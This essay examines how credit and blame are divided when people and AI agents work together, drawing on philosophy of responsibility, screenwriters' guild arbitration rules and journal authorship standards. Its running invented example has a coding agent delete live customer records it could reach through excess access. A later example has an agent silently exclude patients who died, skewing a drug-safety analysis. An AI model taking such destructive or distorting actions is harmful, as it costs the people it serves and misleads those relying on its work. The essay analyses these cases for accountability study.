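# Dividing Credit and Blame in Mixed Teams of People and AI Agents

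## What is there to divide when people and AI agents produce something together?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or changing databases. In an agentic workflow, agents work through a chain of such tasks while people set the goals, approve steps or review results. Several people and at least two organisations normally contribute to the result. If it is good, they may want credit, meaning recognition, which often brings money or a career benefit. If it does harm, somebody has to answer for it. Screenwriters and scientists already have written procedures for dividing credit for joint work. Blame is harder to divide, partly because people use the word to mean several different things.

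In an invented case, an engineer at a retailer asks a coding agent to delete old customer records. The agent plans 400 database changes, and the engineer approves the plan within minutes. The engineer is the reviewer, the person who checks an agent's work before it takes effect. The agent then deletes live records along with the old ones. It could reach them because an operations manager had given it write access to the live database. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its permissions. Nothing interrupted the deletion, because the agent's developer, the company that built it, had included no confirmation step. The retailer loses $900,000.

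### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

The agent issued the commands, so in one sense it caused the loss, but so did the people. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) starts from the standard test that an act or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The agent could not have touched live records without write access, and nothing would have run without the engineer's approval. The developer's failure to add a confirmation box is less clearly a cause, because an engineer who approved 400 changes so quickly (even ten minutes would allow only a second and a half for each) might have clicked through the box as well. Meeting the test only makes someone one causal factor among many. Thompson says that to single out a person as *the* cause, we have to ask whose conduct fell short of what we expect in the circumstances,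 and that is already a judgement about duty.

Blame requires fault as well as causation. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition, under which people are to blame for harms that they caused through faulty actions. Who was at fault over the database depends on details, such as whether the manager granted the access for a one-day migration and forgot to withdraw it, or whether the developer's manual warned against connecting the agent to live data at all. Ignorance is a weak excuse here. On Thompson's account, it excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and people can be blamed without having foreseen the particular mistake, so long as mistakes of that kind were probable. An agent with write access to live data and no confirmation step will probably delete something valuable sooner or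 later, and all three parties were in a position to know that.

Accountability is the duty to explain a result, put it right and accept consequences for it. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can question, judge and perhaps sanction that actor. An actor is therefore always accountable to someone. The engineer answers to the retailer's management, and the retailer answers to customers whose records were lost. The retailer's head of technology may have to answer for the whole incident without ever having heard of the agent, because the post carries that duty.

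Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The retailer has already lost $900,000, and liability determines whether anyone else must bear any of that loss. Liability and blame are separate, and either can exist without the other. Under strict liability, a party must pay even if it did nothing wrong, while a contract that disclaims damages may leave a careless developer owing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that this hides much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility.

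Suppose the job had gone well and the clear-out had saved the retailer $900,000 in storage costs. The engineer framed the task, the manager gave the agent its access, and the developer built the product that did nearly all the work. If the retailer wants to pay a bonus, it has to divide credit for the same acts it would have divided blame for after a loss. The quick approval that looks careless after a loss would probably look efficient after a saving, so whoever describes the contributions has to be careful not to judge them by the outcome.

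Credit and blame also depend on largely the same facts, and agents make both harder to assign. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nobody Did This* that a worker can prompt, review and accept an agent's output, and so own it procedurally, without being able to defend it as their own thinking. They designed a workshop exercise in which groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every agent interaction, and must work out who had the central idea and who should be held accountable if the report's main claim is wrong. The organisers expected the log to settle neither question. Their prediction is weak evidence about logs in general, because they built the exercise to make that point, but they were right to pair the two questions.

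### Many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses are to hold either the superior or the whole group responsible, but Thompson thinks both distort the idea of moral responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and could have done otherwise.

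Accepting the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can leave no one responsible. If everyone in the office approves agents' plans at that speed, the engineer could offer it with some justice, but so could each colleague. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

This approach reaches further into organisations than people tend to assume, but it has a limit. Thompson concedes that after we have blamed every individual as far as is fair, the harm may still be larger than all their faults put together. A few hurried minutes, one generous permission and a missing dialogue box do not seem to amount to $900,000 worth of wrongdoing, and they don't have to, because shares of fault, unlike shares of a loss, need not add up to a fixed total.

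Thompson's remedy is to appoint named overseers in advance, independent and well informed, to find and correct defects in an organisation's structure. If they neglect that job, we know whom to blame next time. He admits the irony that this means more people involved. He also describes the commission on the September 11 attacks, which declined to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks the omission made the report a poorer guide for later decision makers. Any panel that has to agree on a finding will face some of the same pressure.

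The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which lists it as the first of four barriers to accountability. She later worked with Cooper and colleagues to update the four barriers for machine learning. More people are now involved, since developers build on models and toolkits that other companies trained and released, and those components are themselves the work of many people.

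Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard for which nobody is accountable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If it performs as promised, its makers can describe every missed tumour as an expected error. The developer of the coding agent could describe a rare misreading of "old records" the same way. But people chose to release a system with that error rate, and chose where to use it.

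The third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. "The AI deleted the database" is true, but it tends to end the inquiry too early. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but has no intentions. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply the point to agents that delete live systems. They trace the machine's "decision" back to the humans who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. This is a good rule for where to look, but it does not establish that any of those humans was at fault.

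The fourth is ownership without liability. Software firms hold strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add a newer variant in which manufacturers blame the human user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The engineer who approved the plan is an obvious person to blame in this way, and to fill the role that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone.

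### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

The problem of many hands is that too many people are candidates for responsibility, but Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that learning machines can leave no candidates at all. Its premise is that we may justly hold people responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, so the operator is responsible if the machine behaves as specified and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain it can cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to do so, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office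 tower strands an executive for half an hour, and a deal is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this.

Matthias traces how designers gradually lose control of their machines. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct all of it. The designer of a neural network can only test its behaviour from outside. A system that keeps learning in use will make errors as it improves, so its designer has to permit them. An autonomous agent may act where its maker cannot see it. Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which no one is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility. In a footnote, however, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without advertising its dangers, and critics have argued that this concession leaves considerable room for assigning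 responsibility.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, disagreeing with both the pessimists who would halt these systems and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more cautious. He holds that a gap exists only if nobody can fairly be blamed for what a system did because the system is autonomous. Suppose an engineer deploys an autonomous vehicle that she cannot predict, makes no effort to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, partly because she deployed a vehicle she could not predict. Gaps can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs does not rule out such cases, but he challenges those who believe in gaps to identify them, and he doubts that the gaps would matter much.

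The database case as described contains no gap, since several people were careless. If the developer had built the confirmation step, the manager had limited the access, the engineer had read all 400 changes, and the agent had still destroyed live records by a route that no competent person would have anticipated, there might be a gap, with no one to blame. The $900,000 would still be missing and someone would still owe the customers an explanation, which is one reason to keep the four senses apart.

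Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when an AI system does harm, too many people are answerable, rather than too few. He thinks that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if they did everything right. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away, and the family may demand an account from him. By this standard, engineers, testers, managers and users are all answerable for harm done by an AI system. In practice we cannot call them all to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Other philosophers reject the premise, and David Shoemaker holds that the blameless driver is not answerable at all. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of such cases and does not claim conclusive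 proof.

Kiener's position raises a serious objection to the whole idea of shares. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each additional responsible person reduces the responsibility of the rest. Two assassins whose bullets would each have killed the victim are both fully responsible for the death. If each bullet was needed and neither was enough alone, he accepts that responsibility may vary with causal contribution, but which way it varies depends on one's theory of causation. In his sense of answering, a person either has a duty to answer or does not. If he is right, the retailer cannot divide the duty to explain into percentages. It can still divide the bill, because each party's payment reduces what the others owe.

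### Gaps in credit, and who can hold a share

Gaps can arise in credit as well as in blame. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation opens achievement gaps, in which good results are nobody's achievement. If the database clear-out had succeeded, the engineer who skimmed the plan could hardly have called it an accomplishment. Replying in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Tigard shares the worry about automation and meaningful work but finds the notion of a gap conceptually ambiguous. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak version of the thesis, that automation may create such gaps, from a stronger one. Gaps in blame are more urgent to settle than gaps in credit, because a loss that nobody accepts stays with whoever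 suffered it, whereas a retailer can leave credit unassigned without anyone losing money.

Giving the agent a share may accurately describe who did what, but it does not fill either gap. A current agent owns nothing and can spend only the money of a person or a company, so a bonus "to the agent" goes to somebody else and nobody can collect damages from it. Punishing the agent also falls on others. The retailer can revoke its access and the developer can retrain or withdraw the model, which may be sensible repairs, but the two firms bear the expense. Nor can the agent accept blame as a person can, since, as Medsker and Virmani argue, no current system acts on moral principles that it has reflected on and endorsed.

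A person or company must therefore bear any share assigned to the agent, and choosing which one is a substantive decision. Assigning the share to the developer treats the deletion as a product failure, while assigning it to the retailer treats it as a failure of supervision. If nobody chooses, the share will tend to fall to the engineer, whose name is on the approval.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, and research journals have long had to decide who did what in joint work when the contributors disagree and have something to gain. Can procedures built to divide credit, which people want, also divide blame?

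## How does the screenwriters' guild decide who wrote a film?

Hollywood studios often hire several writers in turn to rewrite the same script, and by the end of filming the writers may disagree about whose work it is. In the United States, their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), decides who gets the credit. The Minimum Basic Agreement, the union's collective contract with the studios, gives it this power. According to the *Credits Survival Guide*, the WGA's handbook for members, only the WGA can determine writing credits on projects the contract covers, and no studio can promise a writer a particular credit.

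The full rules are in the WGA's *Screen Credits Manual*. The current edition governs films whose proposed credits reached the Guild after 31 December 2021. There seems to be no later edition, because the *Credits Manuals* page of the Guild's eastern branch (WGAE) has only one manual for films, and the thresholds in the survival guide match the ones in that manual.

### The paper trail

Writers create most of the evidence for a later credit dispute while they are still working on the script. The cover page of every draft must name the first writer, all later writers, and whoever made the current revisions, even if those revisions are trivial. Nobody may remove an earlier writer's name because none of that person's words survive. The WGA tells members to treat the cover page as a record of who changed what, not as a claim to credit. Writers must also keep dated copies and proof of delivery,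 because arbiters can consider only material that reached the studio. A scene described in conversation doesn't count unless it was also written down in a draft or a dated email.

When two or three people put their names on a draft together, the Guild treats them as a team, and a team counts as one writer. Anyone who doubts that one of them helped write it has to object at the time, rather than wait for a credit dispute.

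Writers who join a project late face a harsher presumption. If a later script significantly resembles an earlier one, arbiters must assume that the later writer had access to the earlier material, and no evidence can rebut this. Even a producer's passing remark about an old draft counts as access. The rule is hard on a writer who had the same idea independently, but it saves the arbiters from having to work out who had read or heard what, which they could hardly do from the scripts.

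### Notice, agreement and protest

When filming ends, the studio sends the Guild and every "participating writer" the final shooting script and a Notice of Tentative Writing Credits, which lists the studio's proposed credits. A participating writer is anyone the studio employed on the script or any professional writer whose material it bought. Writers normally have at least 12 business days to protest, or seven if the studio declares an emergency. A writer who does not protest in that time accepts the proposed credits.

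The Guild investigates when the studio may have left somebody off the notice. If the studio disagrees with the Guild's finding, a legal arbitrator decides, and the Guild has to prove that the omitted person belongs on the list. An outsider can therefore decide who is eligible for credit, although the writers' own panel divides it.

The participating writers may also settle the credit among themselves, if they all agree before arbitration begins and choose a form of credit that the contract permits. The studio may not suggest the form. If the writers cannot agree, any one of them can force an arbitration by sending the Guild and the studio a written protest that states what the credit should be. The Guild can also protest, whatever the writers want, if it thinks the studio has misapplied the rules.

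Some proposals go to arbitration even if nobody protests. This happens when the studio proposes credit for a producer or director who shared the writing with others, three writers for a single screenplay credit, or either of two rarer credits, "Screen Story by" and "Adaptation by".

### Three anonymous readers

The writers may disagree about the evidence, for example over whether a draft has the wrong date or whether a document in the file is actually producer's notes, which arbiters may not see. A special committee of three experienced Guild members then holds a hearing, takes testimony and examines documents. It usually meets the writers one at a time and rules straight afterwards. Its ruling binds the arbiters, and writers may not contradict it in anything they later send to the arbiters. The arbiters therefore never have to decide whether a draft is genuine.

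The Guild picks the three arbiters from a list of members with at least five years' membership or three screen credits. At least two of the three must have served on two or more earlier committees. The writers in the dispute see the whole list beforehand and can strike a reasonable number of names without giving a reason. The Guild does not tell the writers or the studio who the arbiters are, and the arbiters do not learn one another's names. The arbiters know the writers only as Writer A, Writer B and so on, in the order they worked.

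The WGA says secrecy protects arbiters, who are volunteers, from retaliation and outside pressure. The industry is small, and a screenwriter who rules against a powerful director this year may want work from that director next year.

Each arbiter, working alone, reads the final shooting script, any source material such as a novel, and the drafts that each writer chose to submit. Arbiters also read work by writers who are not seeking credit, because they could otherwise attribute an earlier writer's scene to a later one.

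Every writer may add a statement, preferably of one to five pages, within 72 hours of learning that the file is complete. The statement may not mention a bonus that depends on the credit, the writer's past successes, letters of support, or the fact that the studio approved the film after a certain draft. Guild staff remove any such material. The Guild keeps the statements confidential, so writers cannot see or answer what their rivals wrote. Confidentiality would be a serious defect if the statements were evidence, but the Guild treats them only as argument and follows the scripts where the two conflict.

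If the three arbiters disagree, they discuss the case in a conference call, still without names, and a majority decides. Each then writes a summary of the reasons.

A writer who loses has 24 hours to ask for a Policy Review Board, another panel of three. The writer can appeal on only four grounds: an arbiter neglected the job, someone put improper pressure on the committee, the committee misapplied Guild policy, or important material has turned up that the arbiters had good reason not to have. The board may not read the scripts to form its own view of who contributed what. It can uphold the decision, send it back to the same arbiters or order a new committee. The whole process, including the appeal, must finish within 21 business days.

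A writer whose only complaint is that the arbiters misjudged the scripts therefore cannot appeal. This makes the system fast and prevents endless rereadings, but it also makes honest errors of judgement permanent.

### How much is enough

Arbiters first separate the story from the screenplay. The story is the basic narrative, idea, theme and outline of the characters' development. The screenplay is the dramatic construction, scenes, characterisation and dialogue. Work on one does not count towards credit for the other, and a writer who earns both credits is credited as "Written by".

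For the screenplay credit, the WGA sets minimum contributions to the final shooting script:

| Writer | Original screenplay | Non-original screenplay |
|---|---|---|
| First writer | More than 33% | More than 33% |
| Later writer | 50% | More than 33% |
| Later writer who is also a producer or director | More than 50% | More than 33% |

Under the guild's rules, a screenplay is "original" only if the studio assigned no source material and the first writer wrote a screenplay before anyone else wrote anything for the project. If one person writes a treatment (a prose outline of the film) and another turns it into the first script, the screenplay is non-original, however inventive it is. Sequels and remakes are always non-original.

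Suppose that Writers A, B and C, none of them a producer or director, contribute 35, 40 and 25 per cent of an original screenplay. A, the first writer, needs more than 33 per cent and gets the screenplay credit. B and C, as later writers, each need 50 per cent, so neither gets it, even though B contributed more than A. Unless B and C have earned a share of the story credit, they will appear only under "Additional Literary Material", a line for participating writers who receive no writing credit. The Guild also guarantees the first writer of an original screenplay at least a shared story credit, so A will receive that too.

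If the same three people had adapted a novel, A and B would both pass the 33 per cent mark and share the credit. B's name would probably come first, since the Guild generally lists the largest contributor first. Whether B gets credit therefore depends on whether there was a novel, which is unrelated to how much B wrote.

Small changes in the shares can matter as much. If A's share of the original screenplay falls from 35 to 33 per cent and B's rises to 42, nobody qualifies. The manual has no express rule for that outcome. The arbiters would presumably have to reconsider their estimates, or the Guild could use its reserved discretion to change its rules for new problems. On a non-original screenplay, three writers can all qualify only if each has between 33 and 34 per cent. Even then, the Guild allows three names on a screenplay only in unusual cases and after an arbitration.

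### Why arbiters may not count lines

The WGA rules out measuring writers' shares by counting lines or pages, because a writer may change many lines of dialogue without altering the film much, or transform a character with a few new ones. The same is true of scenes and structure. Arbiters have to weigh dramatic construction, original scenes, characterisation and dialogue, decide which of these matter most in the particular film, and judge each writer's effect on the whole. This is why the Guild uses professional writers as arbiters. It also advises participants against quantifying their contributions with lists, grids and graphs in their statements, because arbiters tend not to find these persuasive.

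The percentages are therefore judgements. Two careful arbiters, both following the rules, could put A's contribution at 32 and 36 per cent, and only the second would give A the credit. Using three arbiters gives some protection against a single eccentric estimate, but none when the case is close and the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Outsiders have little chance of checking how often this happens, because the Guild asks writers not to discuss the arbiters' written decisions in public.

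Arbiters also estimate only what each writer contributed to the finished film, not their effort or talent. A writer may spend a year on a superb draft and get no credit because the director used none of it. The Guild calls its guiding principle a "true and accurate statement of authorship", but adds that its rules and procedures determine what that is. Under those rules, the accurate statement in the case of A, B and C is that A wrote the screenplay.

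The Guild does not explain in the manual why the first writer of an original screenplay should have this advantage. A plausible defence is that the first writer started with nothing, whereas later writers had a script to improve. The rule also gives later writers less reason to rewrite a colleague's work just to reach the threshold for credit, because they have to replace or add half the screenplay to do so.

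### Producers and directors

The Guild is especially wary of claims to credit by people who had power over the other writers. It calls them "production executives", a term that covers the director and anyone with any kind of producer's credit, even if they did no producing. If a production executive shared the writing with someone who was not one, the credit must go to arbitration before it becomes final, even if all the writers are satisfied with it.

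In the arbitration, the producer or director must prove that he or she worked on the script as a writer and did a full share of the writing. Giving instructions and suggestions, even in writing, generally does not make someone a writer under the contract. If someone else began an original screenplay, the producer or director must also have contributed more than half, whereas exactly half is enough for any other later writer.

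The Guild is similarly cautious about claims of joint authorship. A producer or director who intends to claim joint authorship with another writer must notify that writer and the Guild in writing when the joint work begins. Otherwise, the Guild attributes the whole draft to the other writer. This prevents a director from waiting until the film looks like a success to claim that he co-wrote it, when a junior writer would find it hard to contradict him.

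### When a machine wrote the draft

The 2023 contract extended these rules to text from generative AI. In it, the WGA (2023) and the studios agreed that AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer, and that text it produces is not "literary material", the term for the scripts, treatments and outlines that can earn credit. Under these terms alone, studios could have saved money by generating a screenplay and paying a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. They could then have called the AI draft source material, which would have made the screenplay non-original.

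Under the contract, a studio that gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from must disclose where it came from, and may not treat it as source material when the Guild decides the credits. In one of the contract's examples, a studio gives Writer A a screenplay by an AI system and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who started without assigned material. If the studio later brings in Writer B to rewrite A's version, A is the first writer and B is the second.

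Suppose that 60 per cent of the finished screenplay came from the machine, 15 per cent from A and 25 per cent from B. The earliest script the arbiters could consider would be A's, so they would presumably credit A with 75 per cent, including the machine's share. Writers may use AI themselves only if the studio consents, and no studio may require them to. What they produce with it also counts as their own literary material, and these terms do not require them to tell the arbiters which passages a machine produced.

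The Guild gives the agent's share of the credit to the human who worked on its output. This is not an accurate description of authorship, but the rule is meant to protect writers' pay and standing, and it does that well. Applying the same rule to blame would make that person responsible for the machine's mistakes.

Guild members approved a new four-year contract in April 2026, according to SHOOT's *Screenwriters Overwhelmingly Approve A 4-Year Contract With Hollywood Studios* (2026). The contract keeps all the AI terms of 2023 and adds one on training data. Under the new term, a studio must notify the Guild in writing if it sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on members' scripts (WGA, 2026). The Guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence.

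The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* page for members describes this as notice "including any remuneration for writers", which makes the clause sound stronger than it is. Under the contract, the two sides will only discuss payment to writers, if there is any, at the meeting. A studio that trains its own system on the scripts does not seem to owe any notice under this clause. The 2026 additions do not change the treatment of AI text in credit decisions. In a separate guide, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, the Guild tells members that a studio's duty to disclose AI material covers AI-generated notes on a script.

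### What a credit is worth

Writers fight over credits partly because credits affect their pay. Many contracts promise a bonus for receiving screen credit, and residuals, the payments for reuse of a film or programme, go to the credited writers. According to the WGA's summary of the 2026 contract, a one-hour streaming episode earns $89,370 in residuals over three years on Netflix, Amazon or Disney+, and $36,478 on HBO Max or Peacock, at the rates for the contract's first year. If a programme's audience is equivalent to 20 per cent of a service's domestic subscribers, its credited writers receive a further 50 per cent of the residual, rising to 75 per cent for releases from January 2027.

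The percentages determine who gets a credit, but not how credited writers divide the payments. Under the WGA contract's terms for television reruns, writers who share a credit split its payments equally. If the same principle applied to the adapted novel, A and B would receive the same amount although B had contributed more. C, who contributed a quarter of the screenplay, would receive nothing because that share was too small for a credit.

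A writer may withdraw from credit for personal cause, for instance because the studio has mutilated the work or the film offends the writer's principles. The writer must do so before the dispute goes to arbitration, and the only participating writer on a film may not withdraw. If the other writers object, arbiters decide whether the cause is real. A writer who withdraws loses every right that the credit would have brought. Using a pseudonym instead leaves the payments intact, but only writers paid less than $200,000 for the film have a right to one.

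Writers and studios that sign a contract under the Minimum Basic Agreement give up any claim to damages or an injunction over a credit decision, and any claim for libel or slander against the Guild and its arbiters. Writers also waive claims against the studio for following the decision. Everyone with a stake in the result has therefore accepted the procedure in advance, which largely explains how three anonymous volunteers can make a final decision about such sums within a month or so.

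### Complaints, and the Guild's reasons

In an article from about 2011, the journalist John Hazelton reported that more than 150 scripts a year went through arbitration. That count included automatic arbitrations, so it overstates how often writers disputed credit, and it cannot be converted into a rate without the number of films the Guild handled. A newer count does not seem to be public.

Directors have made some of the loudest complaints. Terry Gilliam burned his Guild card after the Guild at first refused him and Tony Grisoni credit for *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas*, though both eventually received it. Todd Phillips, the director of *Due Date*, argued that its star, Robert Downey Jr, would have had a writing credit if the Guild "actually listened to individuals". The Guild does not listen in that sense, because arbiters go by the scripts on file, and an actor who invents lines on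 the set has usually submitted nothing for them to read. The rule therefore misses real contributions when people work by talking or performing, but the alternative would be to take the word of people with money at stake, some of whom employ the others.

Writers complain more about the quality of the judgements than about the principle. Miles Millar, who has won and lost arbitrations and served as an arbiter, told Hazelton that the system was "extremely flawed" but that he could not think of a better one. Some decisions were exactly what he had expected, while others made him wonder which scripts the arbiters had been reading. The screenwriter John August calls arbitration "an exhausting and imperfect process". We cannot tell from the views of a few prominent people how often arbiters get a case wrong, and it would be hard to find out because there is no independent measure of who wrote a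 film.

The Guild leaves some people out because it believes fewer names make each credit worth more. It discourages minor credits such as "Adaptation by" for the same reason. The "Additional Literary Material" line is a concession to the opposite view, and members argued over it before it was introduced. In October 2021, August summarised one objection, that the Guild has less reason to determine credits if the film lists every writer. He had at first declined to take a side, but a year on the committee that studied the proposal changed his mind. He had lost credits himself without much harm, because people in the business knew he had done the work and kept hiring him. He came to recognise this as survivorship bias, since newcomers whom nobody knows have only their on-screen credits to point to.

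Under the compromise, every participating writer on a feature film can now appear somewhere in the credits. The additional line lists names alphabetically and doesn't describe what each writer did. B, who wrote 40 per cent of the screenplay, gets the same mention as C or a writer whose work the studio discarded entirely.

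## How do research journals record who did what and who answers for it?

Being named as an author on a scientific paper brings credit, which helps in winning jobs and grants. Unlike a screenwriting credit, it also carries a duty to answer for the work if it turns out to be wrong. Journal editors have been trying for almost thirty years to make one record of contributions serve to assign both credit and responsibility.

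### Contributors and guarantors

In *When Authorship Fails*, Rennie, Yank and Emanuel (1997) argued that authorship suited articles by one person but no longer worked for teams. As teams grew and their members specialised, a list of names no longer showed readers who had done what. Credit became diluted, and responsibility even more so. They proposed that journals drop the word "author", name everyone who took part as a contributor, and tell readers what each person had done. Some contributors would also act as guarantors, accepting responsibility for the integrity of the entire work.

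A guarantor is most useful when the list of contributions does not show who was responsible for an error. Suppose one laboratory records doses in milligrams and another, which analyses the data, reads them as micrograms. Each did its own task competently, and the error arose in the handoff between them. The guarantor has to explain the error and get the paper corrected, whoever made it. This is accountability without blame, like that of the retailer's head of technology in the database case.

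In 1998 the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth proposed separating responsibility for a paper from credit for it. A technician may deserve credit for a difficult experiment without being able to vouch for the statistics, and a senior scientist may be the best person to answer for a paper even if she contributed few of its ideas. But people who can get credit without responsibility have less reason to check the work, and few would volunteer for responsibility alone.

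### What an author agrees to

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, kept authors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

1. contributing substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafting the text or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content;
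3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The journal should list as authors everyone who meets all four conditions and thank other contributors in the acknowledgements. A senior scientist could use these conditions to exclude a junior colleague by never showing them the draft, so the committee adds that anyone who meets the first condition must have a chance to meet the others. Obtaining funding or generally supervising the group does not make someone an author.

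Under the fourth condition, authors agree to make sure that a colleague's mistake is fully investigated, not to take the blame for it. They should also know which co-author is responsible for which part. Every author owes this duty in full, which fits Kiener's view that a duty to answer cannot be divided into percentages. The weakness is the familiar problem of many hands, since six people who all owe the same duty may each wait for another to act. The committee requires a corresponding author, who should remain available after publication to respond to criticism, but that person is chiefly a point of contact and does not vouch for the whole paper as a guarantor would.

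The committee also encourages journals to publish what each person did, as Rennie and his colleagues wanted. It concedes that this leaves open how much work, and of what quality, should qualify someone as an author.

When authors disagree on that question, editors should, under the ICMJE's rules, refer the dispute to the institution where the work took place rather than settle it themselves. This makes sense for gathering evidence, because the institution has the laboratory notebooks and can interview the staff, while an editor has a manuscript and some emails. But the institution also employs at least some of the people in the dispute, and may value some of them more than others.

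Universities have been slow to tie credit to accountability in their own rules. In *Integration of Credit and Accountability Principles in Authorship Policies of Science Journals*, Hosseini, Adams and colleagues searched the websites of 146 leading American research universities and found that 59 had authorship guidelines connecting the two. Only 38 put this connection at the top of their guidelines. Guidelines at 60 universities suggested that collaborators meet early to discuss authorship.

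Several of the same people then proposed a remedy in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. In *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) want authorship decisions to rest on transparency, credit and accountability. The proposal carries some weight because its co-authors include the editors-in-chief of *Nature* and *JAMA*, but it is not an official publication of the National Academies.

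According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Scholars Focus on Credit, Accountability, and Transparency in Scientific Authorship Guidelines* (2026), the article argues that members of large, mixed teams cannot always answer for the whole paper and may lack the expertise to review all of it. All authors must still answer for their own contributions, and "at least some authors" must make sure that questions about any part of the work are answered, including parts they did not work on. This role comes close to that of the 1997 guarantor. It would help the reader of a flawed paper only if the journal printed the names of those who held it, because otherwise the reader would have to write to every author.

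### Fourteen roles

The usual way to record contributions is now CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which came into general use in 2015 and has been an American national standard since 2022. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, define its 14 roles, which come down to the following:

| Role | What the person did |
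|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Formed the ideas and aims |
| Methodology | Designed the methods or models |
| Software | Wrote, tested or maintained code |
| Validation | Checked whether results could be reproduced |
| Formal analysis | Analysed data with statistics or other formal techniques |
| Investigation | Ran experiments or collected evidence |
| Resources | Supplied materials, patients, instruments or computing |
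| Data curation | Cleaned, annotated and maintained data |
| Writing – original draft | Wrote the first draft |
| Writing – review and editing | Commented on or revised the text |
| Visualization | Prepared figures and other displays of data |
| Supervision | Led and oversaw the research, including mentoring |
| Project administration | Managed and coordinated the work |
| Funding acquisition | Obtained the money |

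One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. As the guide *Authorship* explains, a team can also mark each person's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting. Take an invented paper on the safety of a heart drug by Ruiz, an eminent professor, Osei, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lund, a doctoral student. Its contributor statement might read:

> Conceptualization: Ruiz (lead), Osei (supporting). Funding acquisition: Ruiz. Supervision: Ruiz. Methodology: Osei. Investigation: Osei (equal), Lund (equal). Data curation: Lund. Formal analysis: Lund. Writing – original draft: Osei. Writing – review and editing: Ruiz, Osei, Lund.

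A reader who finds a mistake in the statistics now knows to ask Lund, which they couldn't have learned from the names alone. The statement also lists nobody under "Validation", which may be its most useful detail for anyone investigating an error, although perhaps the team just forgot to fill it in.

The statement does not give each person's share of the work. "Lead" and "supporting" would cover a split of 55 to 45 as well as one of 95 to 5, and the taxonomy has no rule for weighing a lead in one role against a lead in another. The statement also does not grade the work, so a brilliant analysis and a botched one both appear as "Formal analysis: Lund". The people who maintain CRediT insist that it describes contributions and does not define authorship. For example, Ruiz's funding and supervision are CRediT roles, but they would not have made her an author under the ICMJE's conditions.

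Journals also use CRediT unevenly. In 2024, 22.5 per cent of the research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text on Dimensions, a large index of publications, included CRediT roles. The publisher PLOS requires the roles and stores them as data. Many other publishers print them as a note at the end of the paper, which makes it hard to collect one person's contributions across a career.

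### When an agent did the analysis

Suppose Lund gave the patient records to an AI agent, which cleaned the data, wrote the code and ran the statistics. The agent excluded every patient who had missed the second visit. Some had missed it because they had died, so the drug looked safer than it was. Lund glanced at the output, thought it looked plausible and passed it on.

The contributor statement would be the same, because CRediT has no role for an AI system. Its maintainers have not changed the 14 roles since 2015. One of their new examples of "Formal analysis" is applying AI models to predict outcomes, which treats AI as a tool that a person uses. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues accept that the roles need updating, but they say that researchers have proposed too many different additions for any one list to satisfy everyone, that frequent changes would make the list less usable, and that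 they lack the money and staff for a revision.

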